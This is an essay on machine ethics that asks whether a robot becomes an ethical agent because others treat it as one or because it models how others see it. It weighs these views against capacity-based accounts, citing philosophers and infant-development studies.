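# When an artificial agent counts as an ethical agent: because others see it as one, or because it knows how it is seen

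## The question and the two answers

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a robot or a computer program could ever be an ethical agent, that is, something that can do right or wrong and be answerable for it. This matters in practice because machines are taking on work in which mistakes hurt people. Suppose a care robot on a hospital ward gives a patient the wrong drug and the patient falls gravely ill. The hospital might find that a sensor misread a label, or that a programmer mixed up two dosage tables. Either would be a fault in the robot, and the hospital would repair it or send it back. A nurse who made the same mistake might herself have done wrong, and the patient's family could blame her and demand an explanation. What would have to be true of the robot for its error to be wrong in the same way?

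People easily distinguish a fault from a wrong when the machine is simple. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) gives the example of a toaster that electrocutes its user. The toaster has malfunctioned, and nobody would accuse it of attempted murder. People see medical machines that have killed people in much the same way. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for radiation treatment, massively overdosed six patients within two years and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists the causes, among them software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and exaggerated claims about reliability. Every cause on the list leads back to people, but the analysts who studied the accidents found it hard to divide the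 blame among them.

In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, the philosopher John Sullins asks whether a nurse's duties towards patients carry over to a robot that does a nurse's work. People may be mistaken when they ascribe duties to the robot, misled by its humanlike looks or clever programming. Or the situation may be only partly moral, because the robot lacks something a complete moral agent has. Sullins argues that the situation can be a real moral one, though a novel one, and that the robot can be a real moral agent.

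### Agents, moral patients and companies

In the plainest sense, an agent is anything that makes something happen by acting. A bear that steals food from campers is an agent because it acts with a purpose and responds to what it finds, but few campers would think it deserves blame. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) use this example in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* to distinguish moral agents from agents in general. A moral agent can and ought to guide its behaviour by moral requirements, and deserves blame if it fails to do so without an excuse.

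Most writers use "moral agent" and "ethical agent" for the same thing. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues prefer "ethical" because they mean only a special kind of rule-guided behaviour, and they associate "moral" with full personhood, which they consider a distant prospect for machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders use "moral agent" more broadly. They apply it even to a search-and-rescue dog, because the dog is a source of good or harm and can be corrected, though they do not hold it responsible. That sense is weaker than the one in dispute over the care robot, since a dog can accept correction without being able to answer for what it does.

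A moral patient is something that others can wrong, and to which they therefore owe consideration. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet an ethical agent. It is less obvious whether something could be answerable for its conduct if nobody could wrong it. Formosa and colleagues think that future machines without consciousness might be such a case.

Ethical agency also differs from legal agency. The computer scientist Alan Dix (2017), in *I in an other's eye*, uses companies as an example. A company can hold patents and people can sue it, so it has both protection and responsibility in law. People also use ethical language about companies, but Dix says that most, if pressed, will place the ethical responsibility on the directors or on whoever carried out the deed. He cites no survey for this, and it may not be how everybody thinks. The distinction holds regardless of how many people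 agree, because a legislature can create legal standing by statute but cannot create guilt that way. A parliament could make the care robot legally liable, perhaps to spread the cost of accidents among everyone with a stake in the machine, which is one of the arrangements that Dyrkolbotn and colleagues consider. The family would then know whom to sue, but still not whether the robot had done wrong.

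### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

People can mean several things when they call a machine "ethical", most of them uncontroversial. The philosopher James Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. Others still use and test his scheme. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, examines its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

An *ethical impact agent* is one whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, whether anyone intended them or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner be on time. Any care robot is also an ethical impact agent, because it can help or harm. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and a care robot whose dispenser physically cannot release more than the maximum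 dose. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield compares an ordinary knife, which has an ethical impact, with the blunt plastic knife that comes with an airline meal, which is implicitly ethical because its makers designed it to do less damage.

An *explicit ethical agent* identifies and processes ethical information about varied situations and works out what to do, even when principles conflict. Such a care robot might weigh a patient's refusal of a sedative against the risk that she will fall in the night. Winfield puts his own experimental robot in this category, which simulates the consequences of each possible action and then chooses by rules that minimise harm. He also calls the robot an ethical zombie, because the rules compel its choices and it cannot justify them.

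The last kind is the *full ethical agent*. It too makes ethical judgements and can often justify them, but it also has the features people usually ascribe to one another: consciousness, free will, and intentionality (the capacity to have beliefs and aims about something). Moor's prime example is a normal adult human.

The boundaries are less firm than the names suggest. Moor's *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), which gives an earlier version of the scheme, allows that an implicit and an explicit agent may sometimes differ only in degree. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues object that the scheme sorts machines by their internal reasoning, which is very hard to inspect in complex systems. They propose that an outside observer apply two conditions instead. First, some theory of which actions count as ethical must partly predict the machine's behaviour, and do so better than any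 rival theory. Second, it must be impossible for anyone to guarantee that the machine will always choose an action that theory counts as ethical.

Their example is a robotic floor cleaner that might push a toddler down the stairs. If the cleaner cannot reason about toddlers, the push is a defect, and any blame goes to its developers or to the parents. If it meets both conditions, they say, it has done something wrong unless it has a good excuse. Even explicit agents would then be capable of wrongdoing, not just of malfunctioning. It is not clear that the two conditions are enough to establish this. A well-trained guard dog comes close to meeting them, since it is mostly gentle with children and no trainer can promise that it always will be, but when it bites, people hold its owner to account.

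Moor sets the line higher. He says we can hold a robot that is not a full ethical agent *causally* responsible, and then repair it so that it acts better in future. If he is right, the care robot's error can be its own wrong only if the robot is a full ethical agent. The dispute is partly about whether machines could ever be full ethical agents, and partly about the conditions for being one, which Moor fixes by definition. His conditions are consciousness, intentionality and free will. These are features of the agent itself, which it has or lacks whatever anyone else believes. Dix's two answers instead concern how other people see the agent.

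### Seeing and knowing that one is seen

Both answers involve theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts, wishes and feelings to others. First-order theory of mind concerns what another person thinks. For example, a woman at a bus stop sees a man running for a bus that has already left and understands that he believes he can still catch it. Second-order theory of mind concerns what another person thinks about someone's thoughts, including one's own. The man notices the woman watching and realises she thinks he still expects to catch the bus, so he slows to a stroll to save face, pretending he was only running for exercise.

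On the outside-in account, an artificial agent is an ethical agent when others see and treat it as one. On the reflexive account, it is one when it models how others see and judge it. In Dix's words, a robot becomes an ethical agent "when it perceives that others perceive it so".

Dix also calls the outside-in account "first-order" and associates the reflexive account with "second-order" emotions such as obligation and shame. These labels can be confusing because they do not rank the accounts by how much theory of mind the machine needs, so "outside-in" and "reflexive" are clearer names. The first-order account requires no theory of mind from the machine. If everyone on the ward saw the care robot as an ethical agent, it would be one, even if it could not attribute thoughts to anyone. On the second-order account, the robot must also have some grasp of what those people think of it.

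A third view, the capacity account, rejects both answers. It holds that ethical agency depends on what the agent itself has, such as reasons, freedom or consciousness, whatever others think of it. An agent may also have a model of other people's opinions, but on this view that model is not what makes it answerable. The account stays close to the ordinary conditions for responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most analyses agree on at least three: the person's action helped to cause the outcome, she could know and consider the likely consequences, and she was free to act as she did. The care robot plainly meets the causal condition. Philosophers disagree about what would count as knowledge or freedom in a machine, and they have not settled even which human capacities make people free.

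The capacity account is compatible with different views on whether machines can be ethical agents. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that large language models are not morally responsible, because responsibility requires an agent that bears commitments and attributes its actions to itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, as Sullins reports him, requires an agent to have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. He thought that no machine of his day had these, but saw no reason why a later one could not. Formosa and colleagues describe a "standard view" on which a moral agent needs consciousness to deliberate rationally and recognise moral requirements, but they leave room for a limited artificial moral agency without it.

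### Four cases

To see where the outside-in and reflexive accounts differ, we can ask two questions about any candidate. Do others see it as an ethical agent, and does it model them as seeing it that way? The answers can combine in four ways.

| | It models others as seeing it as an ethical agent | It has no such model |
|---|---|---|
| **Others see it as an ethical agent** | An ordinary adult. Both accounts: an ethical agent. | A pig on trial in medieval Europe. Outside-in: an ethical agent. Reflexive: not one. |
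| **Others do not see it as an ethical agent** | A robot that expects blame although everyone treats it as a tool. Outside-in: not an ethical agent. Reflexive: an ethical agent. | A thermostat. Both accounts: not an ethical agent. |

The outside-in account depends only on whether others see the agent as an ethical agent, and the reflexive account depends only on whether the agent has a model of how others see it. The two accounts can therefore disagree only when one condition is met and the other isn't. The adult meets both conditions, and the thermostat meets neither. Its owner may get angry at it, but nobody seriously asks it for its reasons, and it has no model of how people see it.

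The pig is the first mixed case. Dix mentions that medieval courts tried animals and sometimes hanged them. If the townspeople really held the pig answerable, it was an ethical agent on the outside-in account, but a trial alone establishes only legal standing. The pig was not an ethical agent on the reflexive account, since it presumably had no notion that anyone in the courtroom thought it guilty. Someone who holds the capacity account will not blame the pig either, for the same reason that Formosa and colleagues do not blame the bear.

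The robot in the opposite corner could be the care robot after its mistake. It predicts that the family will think it careless, and it prepares an explanation. The family never asks for one, and the ward sister calls the manufacturer. The robot is a tool with a fault on the outside-in account but an ethical agent on the reflexive account, provided that a mistaken model of other people's opinions is good enough. Dix's verb "perceives" leaves this unclear, since strictly nobody can perceive what is not there. If the model must be correct, the robot fails the reflexive test too, and the accounts differ only on the pig. The table follows the looser reading, on which it is enough that the robot takes others to be judging it. A defender of the capacity account would ask what else the robot has besides that expectation.

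Everyday dealings between adults cannot show which account is right, because adults who hold one another answerable nearly always know that they are doing so, and the two accounts then agree. The accounts differ only when others see something as an ethical agent without its knowing, or when it believes that others see it that way and they do not.

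## The outside-in account

On the outside-in account, the care robot is merely a tool if everyone on the ward treats it as one. If the ward sister and the patient's family had blamed it and demanded its reasons, it would have been an ethical agent, even with exactly the same sensors and software. The account appears to make people answerable because we blame them, which may seem backwards, since most of us assume that answerability comes first. There is still a good case for the account, which starts with how people judge one another.

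### Judging from the outside

Dix introduces the account as an extension of the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine succeeds if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. The judge sees only the messages, not what happens inside the machine. Dix suggests that we could start in a similar way with ethics.

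The outside-in account goes further than Turing's game by defining what it tests for. In Turing's game, a judge's verdict can be good evidence that a machine is intelligent without being what makes it intelligent. Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, points out that any sort of Turing test compares an unknown case with a familiar one and does not try to define the thing in question. Dix's version defines ethical agency by other people's verdict, so if the definition is right, that verdict settles whether the robot is an ethical agent and there is nothing further for them to discover.

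One reason to accept the outside-in account is that people have only ever had outward signs to judge one another by. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, observes that even a court cannot look inside a defendant to see whether he acted freely. It reconstructs the crime from how he behaved and how he appears, and society more or less accepts its verdicts. In daily life people rarely raise the question. They assume that their neighbours can answer for what they do, and anyone who kept wondering whether a colleague really had a mind would seem mad.

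By itself, this proves less than the account needs. Doctors often have only symptoms to go on, but the symptoms are not the disease. A defender has to add that being answerable is a status people give one another. A banknote is money because people accept it as payment, not because of what the paper is made of. Perhaps, in the same way, a person is answerable just because others expect answers from them. Even opponents sometimes define moral agency in words that suggest this. *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency*, which defends a version of the capacity account, quotes an encyclopedia's definition of moral agents as those "expected to meet the demands of morality". But the paper takes "expected" to mean that the agent ought to meet those demands, whatever anyone expects. The definition helps the outside-in account only if "expected" means that other people do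 expect it.

According to Dix, we arguably already judge other humans from the outside. His example is a sociopath, who lacks the innate empathy most people have. Friends and acquaintances may give him some leeway, but they still expect him to keep to the same standards as everybody else, and a court may eventually hold him to account. The example shows that people hold someone answerable without checking for a particular feeling, but not that they would do so if he had no relevant capacities at all. A sociopath can usually understand a rule, foresee what will happen if he breaks it, and decide whether to break it. A defender of the capacity account would say that this is why his friends expect him to behave. The court's judgment adds little support for the outside-in account, since Dix himself separates legal from ethical agency.

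### Punishment and the off switch

Dix also ties ethical agency closely to being a moral patient. The owner of a defective car scraps it, or perhaps keeps it out of nostalgia or gives it to a museum, but nobody feels guilty about depriving the car of its freedom. Dix thinks people have to face the question of a robot's ethical agency only once they feel it would be wrong to switch the robot off or destroy it. If such a robot then harms someone, they must ask whether it deserves to be switched off.

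Suppose that the nurses have worked with the care robot for years and would think it wrong to wipe its memory without good reason. After the robot gives a patient the wrong drug, the hospital proposes to wipe its memory. Nobody would ask the hospital to justify resetting a faulty infusion pump, but the nurses want a justification for wiping the robot, and one possible justification is that it did wrong.

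As Dix mentions, the authorities may destroy a dangerous dog to protect the public, and nobody needs to think the dog deserves it. People can also care deeply about something without holding it responsible for what it does. Dix describes the closure of Faunasphere, an online game in which players looked after simulated pets. Some players took time off work to be with their creatures in the last hours. They were treating the creatures as moral patients, or nearly so, but this kind of grief involves no blame. Being seen as a moral patient is therefore not enough to make something an ethical agent, even on the outside-in account.

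Most ethical theories have agreed with Dix at least that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Floridi thinks that an agent that isn't also a patient would have to be supernatural, like Aristotle's God, which affects the world but can't be affected by anything. People may also link the two in practice. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a survey study, found that people tend to attribute more moral agency to an AI when they attribute to it a greater capacity for experience.

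People might still arrive at the two attitudes in the opposite order. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that a household robot that acts for reasons is an agent even if it has no feelings, so its owner owes it some respect and could not throw it away just because she wanted a new one. Hooker derives this duty from the robot's agency, whereas Dix thinks the question of agency arises only once people feel some such duty. If Hooker is right, the nurses could hold the care robot answerable first and only later realise that they could no longer just discard it. Dix's claim is more convincing as a prediction of when people will start to ask about a robot's guilt than as a condition the robot has to meet.

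### Appearance, description and explanation

Several writers before Dix also tried to settle whether machines are moral agents without looking inside them. They disagree about how much the answer depends on the observer.

Coeckelbergh argues that the capacity account faces a difficulty because nobody can prove that a given machine is free or conscious, and philosophers have trouble proving it even of other people. He therefore leaves the machine's real moral status open and asks how the machine appears to us. He argues that we are justified in ascribing *virtual moral agency* and virtual responsibility to a robot to the extent that it appears to have the capacities we suppose humans have. He thinks people ascribe responsibility to one another on the same basis, so he does not use "virtual" to mean second-rate.

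Coeckelbergh also thinks that some perceptions of an agent are more adequate than others. A nurse who has worked beside the care robot for months presumably perceives it more adequately than a visitor who has seen it once. If the robot did appear to be a moral agent, the right response to its error would be virtual blame, and perhaps virtual punishment, which would require only that the robot look unhappy. Coeckelbergh doubts that such punishment would do any good, and fears that it would make society less humane. In 2009 he thought that no robot yet appeared to be a moral agent, and he wrote that until one did, we should blame the users and designers.

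This view is less outside-in than it sounds. Coeckelbergh claims that a robot's appearance justifies people in treating it as a moral agent, which is weaker than claiming that their treatment makes it one. Someone who holds the capacity account could agree with him, because people must act on the best evidence they have. The robot must also appear to be a free, self-conscious and rational agent with moral sensitivity and imagination, and the capacity account requires an agent to actually have most of these qualities.

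Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, bring in the observer at a different point. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, which is roughly the set of features that an observer chooses to take into account. At a given level, an agent has to have three characteristics:

- *Interactivity* means that it changes its state in response to a stimulus. The care robot comes when a patient presses the call button.
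- *Autonomy* means that it can change its state without a stimulus. The robot sets out on its morning round by itself.
- *Adaptability* means that it can change the rules by which its state changes. The robot learns that one patient refuses tablets before breakfast, and from then on it visits her last.

A nurse who watches the robot at work would find all three properties. A technician with the source code might describe the robot's learning as one fixed program that takes in new data. At that level of description, the rules never change, so the robot is not adaptable and does not count as an agent.

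An agent of this kind is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold, which in software can be a number. An agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the threshold, and morally evil if any action violates it. If the threshold for the care robot is that no patient receives more than the maximum dose, a single overdose would make the robot evil, so the word means much less here than in ordinary speech. Floridi and Sanders say that such an agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility.

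In his later book, Floridi adds that a machine can be accountable without being responsible. He compares engineers to the parents of a serial killer in his thirties. People may blame the parents bitterly for how he turned out, but the parents will not go to prison for what he did. Engineers are likewise responsible for how they design a machine, even if the machine is accountable for its actions. Floridi argues that a machine can be a moral agent even if we can trace its behaviour to its designer. Otherwise, he says, neuroscience might one day force us to conclude that humans are not moral agents.

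The observer chooses the level of abstraction, but whether the robot has the three characteristics at that level doesn't depend on whether anyone sees it as answerable. Coeckelbergh objects to the theory for a related reason. He thinks philosophers should begin with how people experience machines, whereas the theory treats ordinary people as living under an illusion about humans, dogs and machines that experts dispel with technical terms. The method also doesn't guarantee the result that Floridi and Sanders want, since *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to bring out differences between computers and human moral agents.

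Sullins builds on Floridi and Sanders but gives more weight to how observers make sense of the robot. He sets three requirements, each applied at a reasonable level of abstraction. First, the robot must be autonomous in the engineering sense, meaning that nobody else directly controls it. A surgical robot operated by a surgeon in another room would fail. Second, the robot's behaviour must be so complex that observers have to describe it in everyday terms, as intending good or harm. Third, observers must be able to make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent. A robot caregiver would meet this requirement if we could understand its actions only by assuming it believed it had a duty to care for its patients. The robot need only appear to hold this belief. Sullins added in 2006 that such a machine would be remarkable and that nobody yet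 offered one.

Sullins sets an undemanding test for moral agency because he doubts that humans could pass a stricter one. The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord had argued that robots can never be moral agents, and illustrated the point with a robot called PERI. PERI's program determines whether it holds on to a globe, which stands for a good act, or drops it, which stands for a bad one. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape human choices too. If programming rules out PERI, he argues, these influences rule us out as well.

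Sullins's view is more outside-in than that of Floridi and Sanders, but popular opinion still doesn't decide whether a robot is an agent. Who controls the robot is a matter of fact. The other two requirements depend on what observers need to say to understand the robot, and observers can be wrong about that. If a sensor error in reading the label fully explains what the care robot did, nobody has a reason to talk about its intentions, however angry the family is.

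### Do, would or should

These differences show that "others see it as one" can mean at least three things: that people do see the robot as an ethical agent, that they would under certain conditions, or that it is fitting for them to see it that way, whether or not they do or would.

Dix's wording most naturally describes how people actually respond. Suppose that after the mistake the patient's daughter refuses to talk to the manufacturer and wants the robot to tell her why it gave her mother the wrong drug. The nurses feel let down and resent the robot. Resentment is one of the responses that the philosopher P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes. On this reading, the robot is an ethical agent if enough people on the ward respond like this, but not if they just order a new sensor.

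A researcher who went to the ward to apply this reading would have to decide what counts as seeing the robot as an ethical agent, since people's words and behaviour may not match. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, describes people who know that their robot pet is a machine but still stroke it, talk to it and take care that it does not fall. The nurses might likewise scold the care robot all week and then tell the researcher that a machine can't do wrong. Dix seems to favour the considered answer, since he relies on it when he denies that companies are ethical agents. By that standard, the nurses' scolding would not make the robot an ethical agent.

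The researcher would also have to decide whose view counts. Dix speaks of what "we" see and of society's view, but people on a ward can disagree about the robot, and the rest of society may never have heard of it.

On the "would" reading, whether the robot is an ethical agent depends on the conditions under which we imagine people judging it. It may be one even though nobody has formed a view of it, perhaps because it is new. If everybody treats it as one only because its large eyes and gentle voice have misled them, it may not be one. Sullins's view fits this reading best.

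Hooker imagines a household robot that neglects the dishes. When its owner asks why, the robot answers that its joints are beginning to rust and that washing up would make the rust worse. Its mechanic found the rust at a checkup and advised it to stay away from water until it could have a rustproof coating. If the owner can routinely interact with the robot in this way, Hooker says, she can rationally regard it as an agent. She can do so even if she knows its programming well enough to predict everything it does, because Hooker requires only that the robot's reasons *also* explain its behaviour.

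The care robot might pass such a test. If asked about the drug, it might say that two patients had swapped beds and that it had trusted the bed number over the wristband because the wristbands on that ward were often out of date. A nurse who regularly got answers like this might well hold it answerable. If she is then told that the robot feels nothing, she may change her mind, and a defender of the account needs to say which reaction counts. Choosing the first, because the robot has already shown that it acts for reasons, comes close to the capacity account. Acting for reasons would then make the robot an ethical agent, and the nurse's reaction would only be a way of detecting it.

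The "fitting" reading matters because people sometimes refuse to recognise others as agents. Hooker points out that people have at various times chosen not to regard humans of another race or religion as moral agents, although those humans plainly acted for reasons. If only actual attitudes count, the victims were not ethical agents in those communities. On the "fitting" reading they were ethical agents all along, because it was always appropriate to hold them answerable. Hooker is less sure that we *must* regard a machine as an agent when its behaviour looks reasoned. But he thinks that if we choose to treat such a machine as an agent, consistency commits us to regarding it as one. This is partly an outside-in idea, since our choice creates the commitment.

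Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, want philosophers to stop arguing about the conditions for moral agency and ask instead how far we should include machines in practices that normally assume such agency. The answer depends on which kinds of reasons count. The computer ethicist Bernd Carsten Stahl reports a pragmatic argument that, because we cannot reduce what machines do to what people do, we need to ascribe moral responsibility to computers as a manageable solution. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) also starts from the purpose of accountability but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that if this purpose is to maintain or improve society, we should hold only humans to be moral agents.

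Usefulness is a poor guide to whether blame fits, however. Blaming the care robot might spare the hospital a long dispute with the manufacturer, but so might blaming a junior nurse who was not involved. To show that the robot is a fitting target, one would have to point to a feature of the robot, such as its ability to act for reasons, or to its relations with the people around it, such as the role they gave it and the trust they placed in it. If the robot's own abilities make blame fitting, the "fitting" reading is the same as the capacity account. It remains an outside-in account only if those relations are what make blame fitting.

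### Gaining and losing ethical agency

If actual attitudes decide the matter, a machine can gain or lose ethical agency without any change in itself. Suppose the nurses regard the care robot as a colleague until a new ward sister arrives and tells them to stop talking to it. Within a month they think of it as an appliance. Its software is the same, but on this account it is no longer an ethical agent. This sounds odd, though plenty of things change status this way. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies on the other side of the world, and a banknote stops being money when the bank withdraws it.

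A machine can also be an ethical agent in one community and not in another. If two wards shared the care robot, and the first treated it as a colleague while the second treated it as an appliance, the same mistake would be wrongdoing on the first ward and a malfunction on the second.

Coeckelbergh's later work comes close to accepting this. In 2013 he argued that moral standing grows out of relations, so that to know a robot's standing we would need to know its history, its place, and its dealings with people and other machines. A robot can appear differently to different people, and no way of seeing it is automatically correct, so he speaks of a "plurality of truths". He still thinks some ways of seeing are better than others, but holds that we can compare them only by looking at particular encounters. This is more fully outside-in than his account of virtual moral agency, because it no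 longer contrasts how a robot appears with a real status that might differ. He means it to cover both moral agents and moral patients, though *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses it, along with the philosopher David Gunkel's similar account, under moral patients. A community may come to owe a robot something by caring about it, but the account is harder to extend to agents, because it is less clear how blaming a robot could make it guilty.

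Another difficulty is that Dix does not say whether an act's wrongness depends on attitudes at the time or on later ones. Suppose nobody on the ward has any view of the robot when it gives the patient the wrong drug, but the family begins to blame it a week later. If only attitudes at the time count, the robot did nothing wrong and the family is blaming it for a malfunction. If later attitudes count, people could turn last year's malfunctions into wrongs by changing their minds.

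The "would" reading avoids most of this. The new ward sister can change how the nurses see the robot without changing how they would see it after, say, a year of asking it for its reasons. The robot's standing would still differ between two communities that would respond differently to the same long acquaintance, and it could still change over time if people's standards changed. On the "fitting" reading, the robot's standing depends on what makes blame fitting. A robot that moved from a ward that trusted it to one that ignored it might lose its ethical agency if trust made blame fitting, but not if its ability to act for reasons did.

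## The reflexive account

On the outside-in account, the care robot stopped being an ethical agent when the new ward sister got the nurses to treat it as an appliance. On the reflexive account, the nurses' change of mind would not be enough. The robot would remain an ethical agent as long as it believed the nurses held it answerable, and it might stop being one only when it noticed that they no longer did.

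Dix draws this account from a theory of where self-knowledge comes from. He thinks our ancestors learned to understand one another before they understood themselves, and that a machine could learn in the same order. If it learned how people see it, it might also learn that they judge it.

### From understanding others to understanding oneself

A common explanation of theory of mind is that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. A woman who sees a man running for a bus imagines running for it herself, notices what she would want, and concludes that he wants the same. This assumes that she already knows her own thoughts. Dix doubts that this knowledge comes easily, because experts find it hard to explain how they think even about their own work. He also doubts that it could have evolved before the ability to understand others. Complex abilities evolve in small steps,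 each of which has to be useful at the time. Knowing one's own thoughts helps a playwright write a soliloquy, but that cannot be why early humans acquired the ability.

He proposes four stages in the opposite order. At the first stage, an animal only reacts to its surroundings, as rabbits do when they run from people crossing a field.

At the second stage, the agent predicts how other creatures will react. A hunter who knows that sudden movements frighten bears can creep up on one slowly, or jump up to drive it towards a companion with a spear. He needs some model of what the bear is thinking, but he doesn't have to imagine being a bear.

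The third stage begins when people apply this skill to one another. In Dix's example, a man carrying a spear walks up to a woman who has a hand axe beside her. If she picks up the axe, his obvious response is to raise the spear. But if he realises that she picked it up only because she thinks he is aggressive, he can lower the spear and avoid a fight. His model of her now includes her model of him, which is second-order theory of mind.

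At the fourth stage, he adopts her model as his own. He has learned to think about his intentions as she sees them, and gradually he can think about them without thinking of her. "She thinks I want to fight" becomes "I want to fight", or "I don't". Dix compares this to Dennett's suggestion that people first talked to themselves aloud and later left out the sound. He calls the resulting self an "accident of sociality" because it is a by-product of a skill people needed for dealing with others.

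In the last step, the man must see that the woman is wrong about him before he lowers his spear, and it seems he can see this only if he already knows that he means no harm. In that case, he knew his own intentions before he borrowed her view of them. Dix could reply that the man only needs to *have* a peaceful intention, not to know that he has it, and that he lowers the spear because fighting is not part of what he is trying to do. But the man must later learn to tell which of her ideas about him are accurate, and on this Dix says only that people's models of themselves come to match their feelings as better models bring more benefit.

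He offers this account of human evolution only as a plausible story, not a proven one, because thoughts leave no fossils. He uses "consciousness of self" to mean the ability to notice one's own thoughts, wishes and intentions. He does not try to explain conscious experience, such as what it is like to see a blue sky. As far as his argument goes, a machine might have that ability without feeling anything.

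### Evidence from infants and children

Dix looks for a similar order in childhood. Around their first birthday, infants who follow an adult's gaze from object to object may find the adult looking at them, and at about the same age they show the first signs of shyness. Toddlers who fall over often look round for an adult before they cry. Children also talk about other people's mental states at least as early as they talk about their own. Dix accepts that this evidence, though consistent with his theory, shows only that the two kinds of understanding develop together, not that understanding others comes first.

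Later experiments support him more directly. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) showed infants a video of a person watching an object move into one of two hiding places. A curtain then blocked her view while the object rolled into the other hiding place. When the object reappeared, the researchers measured the infants' pupils, which widen in surprise. Nine-month-olds seemed to expect the object where the person wrongly believed it to be, although they had watched it move. Eighteen-month-olds seemed to remember where it really was. *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory* (2023) had already reported a similar error at eight months that disappeared by twelve months.

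Infants seem to stop giving priority to other people's views as they form an idea of themselves. Researchers often test for this idea by secretly putting a mark on a child's face and seeing whether she touches it when she looks in a mirror. *How does the developing mind construct a self?* argues that infants begin with no representation of themselves, and reports that about half of children in Western cultures pass the mirror test by eighteen months. In *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy* (2025), researchers assigned some objects to the infant and others to a puppet. Infants who failed the mirror test remembered only the puppet's objects, while those who passed tended to remember their own. The two groups did not differ in age. An infant would need a perspective of her own for it to conflict with someone else's. *Emerging Self-Representation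 Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict* (Yeung, Askitis and colleagues, 2022) found that infants who passed the mirror test showed more signs of mental conflict when another person's view of a scene differed from theirs, at least in the more demanding version of the task.

These findings fit the claim that others come first, but they don't show that children follow the route Dix describes. The nine-month-olds adopted another person's view of an object, but the experiments did not test whether they could adopt another person's view of themselves, as the man with the spear has to. Tebbe and colleagues also found that infants who made the memory error were no better at anticipating where the person would reach. This result fits Dix's story badly, because in it people model one another to help them predict what others will do.

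The philosopher Peter Carruthers defended a similar order in 2009. He distinguished four possibilities: that people understand themselves and others by separate faculties, that a single faculty gives them two kinds of access, that self-knowledge comes first, or that understanding others comes first. He argued for the last, holding that people know their own thoughts by applying to themselves the faculty they use to interpret others. This supports part of Dix's theory but makes another part unnecessary, because if the man with the spear can interpret himself directly, he does not need to consider the woman's opinion of him to do so.

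Some kinds of self cannot come from other people. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024), in *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, review evidence that infants have a "minimal self", a sense that their body is theirs and that they cause its movements, before they have theory of mind. Dix can accept this, since he agrees that babies explore their own bodies from the start and his claim is about knowledge of one's own mind. But being answerable for something includes a sense of having caused it, and infants don't seem to need other people to have that sense.

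There is also evidence that people act on what others think of them by the age of five. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, gave 96 five-year-olds a sticker game. Some were one sticker short and could finish only by taking one meant for another child. They stole in 24 per cent of cases when alone but in 4 per cent when an unfamiliar child was watching. Others had a sticker to spare and gave it away in 11 per cent of cases when alone and 28 per cent when watched, though this difference was not statistically significant.

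The same researchers let fourteen chimpanzees pull a rope that moved food out of another chimpanzee's reach. The chimpanzees pulled it in 23 per cent of cases when unobserved and in 20 per cent when a high-ranking male was watching, which is practically no difference. They were also no more helpful when he was watching. This fits the gap between the second and third stages, since earlier experiments that Dix cites suggest that chimpanzees keep track of what others have seen. But it is hard to know why his presence made no difference. The chimpanzees may not have realised that he could form an opinion of them, or they may have realised it and not cared.

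### A robot built in the same order

Most of the artificial consciousness projects Dix discusses start by copying the brain's low-level machinery or by programming a model of conscious thought. Dix would start instead with the people around a robot. At first the robot would learn simple connections, for example that waving its arm brings someone over. It might want attention without knowing that it wants anything.

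Next, the robot would learn to recognise people's goals. If a person building with blocks seems to be collecting the red ones, the robot would push a red block towards her. It would need some motive to cooperate, perhaps a tendency to adopt the goals of anyone it sees struggling. Finally, engineers would give it simple models of people that include those people's models of the robot, so that it would also have a model of itself.

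Dix argues that giving a robot self-knowledge directly would be harder, because its drives will probably take the form of a neural network or a complicated set of probabilistic rules. The robot could not read these, just as people cannot read their own unconscious. To tell the robot what it wants, engineers would have to translate its drives into terms such as "wants to help". People already describe one another in such terms, so a robot that models their descriptions of it can use the same terms from the start.

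But the description may be false. Dix imagines a frightened robot in a standoff with another robot. It acts aggressively because looking confident makes it safer, and it may come to believe that it is confident. He calls this bravado and says adolescents do it too.

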